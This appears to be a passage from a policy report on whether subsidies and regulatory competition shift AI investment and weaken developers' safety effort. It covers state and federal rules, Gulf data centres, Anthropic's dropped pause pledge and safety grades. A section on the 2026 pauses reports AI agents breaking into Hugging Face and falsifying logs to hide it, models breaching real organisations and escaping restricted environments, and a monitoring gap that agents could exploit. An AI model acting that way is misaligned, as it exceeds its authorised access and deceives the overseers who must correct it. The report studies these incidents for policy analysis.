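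Movement across borders was smaller. Rema Hanna (2010) found that the same rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. Heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

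These findings suggest that a site rule can shift a lot of new investment to the next county but much less abroad. Data centres face similar site rules. Elon Musk's company xAI put gas turbines for its second large site near Memphis across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. This is the closest thing AI has to a pollution haven, but Southaven also had a disused power plant for sale, so the lenient rule may not have determined xAI's choice.

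The analogy is weaker for rules on frontier models. A factory can escape an air-quality rule by moving and still sell to the same customers, but a developer that leaves California or Europe is still bound by any rule that applies to models sold there.

### What data-protection law did to European investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a market rule that covers many AI companies, took effect in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. In the first version of their study (2018), the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week than the American trend implied, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The results cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act. They also depend on the assumption that European and American funding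 would otherwise have moved together.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps in Google's store, and that the arrival of new apps then fell by half. The law applied to apps offered to users in Europe wherever the developer was based, so developers could not have avoided it by moving. Its main effect in this market was to reduce the number of products, though some of the lost apps may have misused personal data.

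The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarises, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Her account is compatible with the venture-capital result, because the gap existed long before 2018 and the GDPR could have widened it a little without being the main cause.

The AI Act's effect on investment is harder to isolate, because its duties took effect in stages during a worldwide AI boom. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The deal shows that investors will fund a European developer under the Act, but not how much they would have invested without it.

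### Washington's attempt to pay states for lighter rules

The US federal government has tried to use funding to loosen state AI rules. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The White House also promised not to interfere with prudent state laws, but it did not define "prudent".

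Trump went further in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Agencies were to examine whether they could reserve discretionary grants for states that had no such law or signed an agreement not to enforce it, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. States on the list would also lose "non-deployment" money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme for rural broadband. This is the money left over after states have paid for their networks.

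The sums matter to state budgets. About $21 billion of BEAD money remains (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). New Hampshire received $18.6 million for networks and has nearly $200 million left over, or about $140 per resident. None of this money goes to AI developers. The federal government is trying to change states' rules directly, without any company having to threaten to leave.

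The legal basis is uncertain. A president can attach a condition to federal money only where Congress has allowed it. Lawfare notes that Trump relied on provisions about approving states' plans and using the funds, and that he applied the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* raises the constitutional objections that AI rules may have too little to do with broadband and that the threat may be coercive. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a low drinking age, but in 2012 it stopped the federal government from threatening all of a state's existing Medicaid funding.

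So far, the condition is mostly a threat. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws was still stalled, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported no sign that Washington had withheld money. By the end of September, the broadband agency had not issued the guidance that would put the condition into effect. In October, the attorney general merged the Justice Department's AI task force into a larger one that mainly pursues misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

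States have kept legislating. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, against 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session. States with new laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, and states without them $921 million. A new law in California would bring the averages to about $780 million and $874 million, going by its allocation of $1.86 billion. (Brennen gives these last two figures the wrong way round.)

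Brennen sees no simple pattern linking the money to the laws. The comparison is crude because it uses each state's whole allocation, while the order threatens only the money left over. He also suggests that the order changed what states regulate. The order exempted child safety and data-centre infrastructure, and states then passed many laws on both.

Federal pressure had a clearer effect on individual bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House used that word to the leader of Utah's Senate about a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor later unseated a senator and plans to bring the bill back. Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department,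 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Both are examples of politicians weakening rules under pressure, but neither involves a known relocation.

A state that disliked an AI condition might also take the money and fight the condition afterwards. A separate federal condition on California's broadband money restricted the state's enforcement of some telecoms rules. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) describes campaigners urging the governor to refuse $1.42 billion because of it. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted the funding but still wanted to enforce its rules.

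The federal threat may weaken further in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The leading House bill on frontier AI would originally have barred states from adding certain duties, but its Democratic co-author now wants to preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does.

### Data-centre tax breaks and the search for power

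Subsidies are more likely to determine where data centres go. Most large American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. An exemption from a 6% tax saves a company $600 million on $10 billion of equipment, and the company saves again whenever it replaces its chips. By comparison, the largest fine for one violation of California's frontier-AI law is $1 million.

Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment that received the state's tax exemption would not have come without it. That is far above Bartik's range for ordinary incentives. The difference is plausible because a data centre needs few local workers and spends most of its money on equipment that the state would otherwise tax. But the auditors, like Slattery, could not observe what companies would have done without the exemption.

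Many US states made their laws less friendly to data centres in 2026, the opposite of what we would expect during a boom if states were competing by relaxing every rule that burdens them. Brennen counts 28 new state laws on data centres by July, and both parties passed laws that tightened control. Washington State ended an exemption for replacement equipment, and Maine excluded data centres from a tax break on business equipment. Oklahoma now requires utilities to charge large customers for the costs they create. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on data centres, which the governor vetoed, and a New York moratorium was awaiting the governor's decision in July. Voters' worries about electricity bills evidently mattered more in these states than the fear of losing a project.

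Getting power sooner can matter more than a tax break. In Northern Virginia, the local utility warned in 2024 that new large data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. If a data centre would earn $2 billion a year after running costs, connecting one year sooner is worth more than three times the $600 million tax break. This helps explain why developers based in California train models in Texas. Construction at the Texas site that became OpenAI's main Stargate campus began in 2024, more than a year before California's governor signed the state's frontier law, so the builders cannot have chosen Texas to avoid that law.

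Strict limits on sites can still move data centres abroad when a good alternative is close. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to early 2022 because of their use of land and power, then resumed approvals under efficiency standards. In neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, including sites that companies had only planned or begun building. Investment moved and the rules changed, but the dispute was about electricity, and Singapore had no power to spare for many of the data centres it lost.

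### American data centres in the Gulf

The largest AI projects to leave rich democracies are in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the first one-gigawatt section, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, has agreed projects with several American firms, including a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

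Some investment has gone abroad, but there is little reason to think that lighter safety rules drew it there. When the companies agreed these deals, the United States had no binding federal safety law for frontier models for them to escape. The Gulf states offered cheap energy, quick permits and large amounts of state capital. Some of this capacity may also add to American investment rather than replace it, because American sites could not have supplied the power as quickly.

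In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of G42 and Humain, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those on its own soil. A developer that uses the campus therefore remains under American control in important respects, at least while the chips need American licences and replacement parts.

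Location also affects safety because a government with physical control over a data centre might seize it, try to copy a model's parameters or refuse entry to foreign inspectors. The 2026 war in the Middle East adds the risk of attack. A country that moves its most advanced AI work to the Gulf would have to weigh these dangers even if Emirati and American safety laws were identical.

### Europe's postponed duties

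European leaders promised more investment and lighter burdens on developers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to ORF Middle East. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for most high-risk uses, a 16-month delay, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a 12-month delay.

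This is a clear case of changing rules with competitiveness in mind, but the Commission also acted because standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. A government with no interest in attracting investment might also have postponed duties that companies did not yet know how to meet.

The delay gives companies little reason to move to Europe. The duties apply mainly to systems that people use in the EU, so an American seller of hiring software gets the same extra 16 months as a German one. European companies may benefit proportionally more, because they tend to make more of their sales at home. The postponement does not affect the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and those duties are the most relevant to the risks of a race between frontier developers.

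### States that regulated the frontier anyway

California enacted a frontier-AI law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. The three states are among those with most to lose if developers leave, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all still have their headquarters in California. In November 2025, five months after New York's legislature passed its bill, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre programme with sites in Texas and New York.

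The lack of an exodus is only modest evidence that strict rules are harmless, because these rules cost little to comply with. A company that already publishes a safety framework can meet much of California's law with documents it would have written anyway. The three states' experience doesn't show what would happen if a state required a six-month wait before each release.

Looking only at laws that passed also leaves out bills that failed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a much stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made it easier to sue them for serious harm. Industry had warned that the bill would push AI work out of the state. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used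 them. If the threat that companies would leave helped to block the bill, competition over location affected regulation before any company could move.

### The dispute over regulatory arbitrage

AI companies have warned governments for years that strict rules would push investment elsewhere. According to Abiri, OpenAI argued in a 2025 letter to the White House that regulatory arbitrage would drive development to places with minimal oversight. It told the British government that investment and talent would go where rules encouraged AI development. Congressman Nick Langworthy made the argument in geopolitical terms. In a statement released by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, he warned that the United States could not let a patchwork of state rules weaken its competitive edge, or let China set the rules for the world.

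Most of these warnings are forecasts by people with an interest in lighter rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but considering a move does not commit them to one. The submission that reports the survey also points to shortages of capital and talent.

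Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued in December 2026 that conflicting state laws could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would deprive residents of a service without moving any AI development. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but this estimate doesn't measure relocation either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption that CCIA assumes.

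Abiri calls the industry's position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that good rules often help companies by making their obligations predictable. For example, start-ups that joined a British programme for testing financial products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more money. After American drug companies began paying fees to the drug regulator, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. He also argues that California's requirement for carmakers to sell electric vehicles helped create Tesla.

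These examples weaken the claim that regulation always slows an industry, but they don't show where companies go. The drug regulator became faster partly because it could hire more reviewers, which is an argument for funding regulators well. Abiri describes a meta-analysis as proof that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but in his footnote he describes it as a finding about productivity. A survey he cites on investors' wish for clear rules was about digital assets, not AI. Tesla is more useful as an example of a market rule, because California's requirement still applied to the cars it sold in the state after it moved its headquarters from there to Texas in 2021.

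Abiri's account of China gives some support to both sides. Chinese rules delayed the search company Baidu's chatbot by about six months in 2023, though later models cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what to submit. Six months is a serious delay in an industry where leads are often shorter, so the companies are right that rules can slow them down. But Baidu stayed because its customers were in China.

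He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and reports that Britain delayed a planned AI bill partly because ministers feared scaring off investment. That delay and the Utah and California bills suggest that fear of losing investment has so far changed AI rules more than the rules have changed where companies invest. A government may give way to a threat that the company would never have carried out, because the government doesn't know what alternatives the company has.

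| Case | Did investment move? | Did rules change? | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding conditions | Not shown | Utah's bill died under federal pressure; no general effect of the money shown | AI bills before and after December 2025 in states with large and small shares of leftover broadband money |
| Data-centre tax exemptions | Probably, between states | Several states tightened rules in 2026 | Requests for grid connections in Washington and Maine, compared with neighbouring states, before and after the tax changes |
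| Gulf campuses | Yes, but lighter safety rules are not shown to be the reason | American chip licences added conditions | Companies' ranked lists of possible sites, with power prices and connection dates |
| EU delay | Not shown | Yes, partly for competitiveness and partly because standards were late | Funding for European firms with high-risk products, compared with other European AI firms, before and after the delay |
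| Frontier laws in three states | Not shown | States adopted new rules; fear of departures may have helped to defeat a stricter California bill | Where developers add research staff each month, and what compliance costs them |

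## What has happened to safety effort under competition

Racing models predict that developers under pressure will put less into safety, and subsidy models predict that public money could raise or lower safety effort. To test these predictions, researchers would need to know how much safety work governments and companies did before and after the competition grew. Companies publish little of this information, so the evidence consists of partial measures, each of which can mislead.

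### How to measure safety effort

Public budgets are the easiest figures to find, but governments decide what to call safety and sometimes change the definition. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to ORF Middle East, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. A rise in the institute's budget could therefore hide a cut in some kinds of safety work.

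The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that the number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but that these papers made up only about 2% of AI research. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of safety effort because they leave out work that companies keep private and include work that makes models more useful as well as safer, such as training them to follow instructions.

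Safety staff numbers are hard to interpret because an engineer may work on both safety and performance in the same week. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Some members left and others joined different teams, so the disbanding doesn't show how much safety work the company stopped doing.

The share of compute that a developer devotes to safety is the measure closest to safety effort in the models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received it. Outsiders could not check whether it had. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly as the company's total compute grew. If that total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023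 stock would be less than 1% of the 2026 stock.

Testing time is easier to observe. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had about six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with newer models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its testing more efficient. A week of automated testing may well check more than a month of testing by hand, but one GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

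Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps its promises, but this measure favours companies that promise little. A developer that never offered to pause development, for example, does not break a promise by continuing.

### Public money for safety and for capacity

The next table compares one identifiable safety budget in each place with a major programme for AI or chip capacity. The American safety figure comes from the statement accompanying the 2024 appropriations, the British one from the institute's published budget, and the European one from a Commission call for tenders. The capacity figures are for the programmes described at the start, with the CHIPS Act money spread over five years and the British plan over four.

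| Government | Money for AI safety | Money for capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $10m for the federal AI safety institute, fiscal 2024 | $10.6bn a year for chips | 1 to 1,060 |
| United Kingdom | About £66m a year for the AI Security Institute | £500m a year for the AI plan | 1 to 8 |
| EU | €9.1m for technical help with testing models | About €1bn committed to gigafactories | 1 to 110 |
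| China | No comparable figure | 60bn yuan AI fund | Cannot be calculated |

These ratios can't be used to rank the four by how much they care about safety. Only part of the American chip money supports AI, though even if that part were a tenth, the ratio would still be 1 to 106. The American safety figure is two years old and leaves out research funded by the defence department and the National Science Foundation. The British plan may already include the institute's money. The European contract runs for several years and excludes the cost of staff at the Commission's AI Office, who enforce the AI Act but also promote the use of AI.

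Most of China's AI safety work happens inside institutions that also build AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, is a network of existing research bodies. The state-supported Shanghai AI Lab has published a safety framework, but the framework doesn't show how much the lab spends on safety.

A low ratio is also weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because testing a model costs much less than building the data centre that trains it. The absolute sums are more informative. The three safety budgets in the table total about $108 million, which Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend on capital projects in less than an hour and a half. Britain's institute has nearly nine times the 2024 budget of its American counterpart, although most of the developers whose models it tests are American.

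Politics seems to explain this difference better than a shortage of money. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice-president J.D. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to ORF Middle East. The American institute's head had already left, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

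### Safety conditions on public support

Governments routinely attach conditions to subsidies, but few of the conditions on AI funding concern safety. Under the CHIPS Act, recipients had to limit their expansion in China for ten years, and applicants seeking more than $150 million had to submit childcare plans. A condition on model safety would have made little sense in that program, because chipmakers don't train frontier models.

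The closest American attempt was an order that President Biden issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office, directing agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres. Companies would have paid the full cost of construction, followed security guidelines and helped to evaluate the national-security risks of the models they developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data centre under those terms. His replacement order offered large data centres loans, grants and tax incentives without requiring any evaluation of models. His administration has since tried to attach a condition to broadband funding that would penalise states for regulating AI.

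Public compute has come with safety aims more often. The American pilot programme for sharing research compute, which began in January 2024, reserved its first call for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that offers researchers grants and computing time to study how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. These programmes pay for safety work directly, which models suggest is better than subsidising all compute. But they mostly support academics and small teams, so they have little influence on how frontier developers divide their resources.

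### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The company pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the rewrite did not lower any safeguards already in place.

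Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, RAND thinks that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and will probably require help from national-security agencies.

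Company statements to the press put more weight on rivals. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost cites a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

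Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision from July, the company's promises depend on what its competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will at least match their overall risk reduction and delay if necessary.
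- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. None of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in many models of AI races. Its promise to delay when it leads would rarely apply if leads stayed as short as they have been. Its promise to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

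The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the policy's second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. One critic replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

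Competition is a plausible but unproven reason for the change, because a company that only wanted to release models sooner would have offered the same explanation. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, had not yet arisen, so it was responding to a disadvantage it expected later. Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the older policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A pledge that gives a company a reason to understate danger may be worse than a weaker pledge that it reports on honestly.

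### Clauses that let others follow

Developers other than Anthropic have also made their safeguards depend on rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such provisions, explicit or implied, in the frameworks of six of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025.

A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise meaningfully, to admit the change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still allows weaker security for a model no more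 capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's release can make Meta's model count as less dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon use vaguer comparisons with tools already available.

These clauses make some sense. If anyone can download a model that helps with a given attack, locking up a second model with the same ability prevents little harm. Williams and colleagues object that a company rarely knows enough about a rival's model to judge this. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add harm even without new abilities. Small concessions can add up too. If each release may carry 5% more risk than the riskiest model before it, risk can be 63% higher after ten releases, even though no company has made a large change.

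These clauses give companies permission, and a company that publishes one may not have used it. But few companies have a person or department with the authority to resist using one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found a median score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

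### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. A panel of experts assesses the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave no company a grade higher than C+.

| Company | December 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
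|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the summer scores. All three leaders slipped, but by so little that a different panel might have reversed the change. The panel did find a clear change in the companies' pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, so a company can weaken or drop a pledge and still improve its ranking.

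The three companies that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came last. Mistral works under the strictest AI law of the three, so location alone is a poor guide to how carefully a company behaves. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so a developer that does good safety work without publishing it scores badly. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The institute openly uses the index to pressure companies through their reputations, which gives it an interest in finding fault, although it publishes its criteria and the scores behind each grade.

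### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that developers still slow down for safety comes from the months after those grades. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

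OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives a second reason for the pause, early evidence that the then-unreleased Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.

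Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August the company said that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier it had dropped its formal pledge to pause, but it paused anyway, so broken or abandoned promises are a poor measure of what a company will do.

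OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

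METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have exploited one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

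The two OpenAI pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half as long as the typical leading model has held the top score. A company that feared losing everything by coming second would be unlikely to give up that much time. But each pause covered only some kinds of work, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Its new monitoring may be a larger and more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. If that activity accounted for a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would take up 5% of the total, the same share that goes to all safety work in Gan's model.

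### Why the developers paused

The incidents are the most obvious explanation for the pauses, because each pause followed one within weeks or days. Unlike the disasters in racing models, they harmed organisations that could identify the developer and complain, and the developer could see what had gone wrong and fix it. A company might slow down after such an incident but keep racing despite a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

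Fear of liability probably helped. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Fines for breaking AI safety law are a much weaker incentive. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI takes in more than that in 15 minutes, even on the lower of the two recent revenue estimates.

Customers give developers another reason for care. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computer systems wants the agent to stay within its authorised scope, so a model that exceeds that scope is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. This commercial motive may explain the shelved release better than concern for the public does. It also suggests that competition can support some kinds of safety, but customers are less likely to pay for protection against harms to other people, such as an attack with a biological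 weapon that a model helped to build.

Government pressure is harder to assess. The White House reached its agreement with developers on 29 September, too late to explain the August pauses, though companies may have paused in the hope of avoiding stricter measures. Rivals' conduct doesn't explain the pauses well either. Anthropic's pause may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause, but the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that not every competitor slowed down.

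### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack systems in unintended ways.
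2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator it is comfortable with.

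Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An audit could slow a company if it exposed a fault that took months to repair, but Gan finds that audits alone do not slow a race. A useful audit would still make development at a given speed less dangerous, as the METR and Redwood review shows. An agreement to delay releases would go further, but companies that made one among themselves would risk breaking competition law, so it would probably need government support.

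### The US–China dialogue

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. InfoCom pointed out that the White House announcement set no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose.

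The agenda grew a little in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

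A channel for reporting AI incidents between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an act of war. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Companies have a reason to resist, because a report to a foreign government could expose secrets or invite blame.

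Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits the speed of development or provides for inspections, which the models of repeated racing suggest an agreement on speed would need. A government could honestly report every accident and still hide a programme that had not yet had one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The two governments are still competing while they talk about accidents. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

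### Whether subsidies caused any of this

Subsidies, private investment, commercial rivalry and hostility to regulation all grew during the same few years, as AI systems became more capable. Any of these could have weakened developers' safety promises, and none of the budgets, gradings or company records above separates the effect of subsidies from the others.

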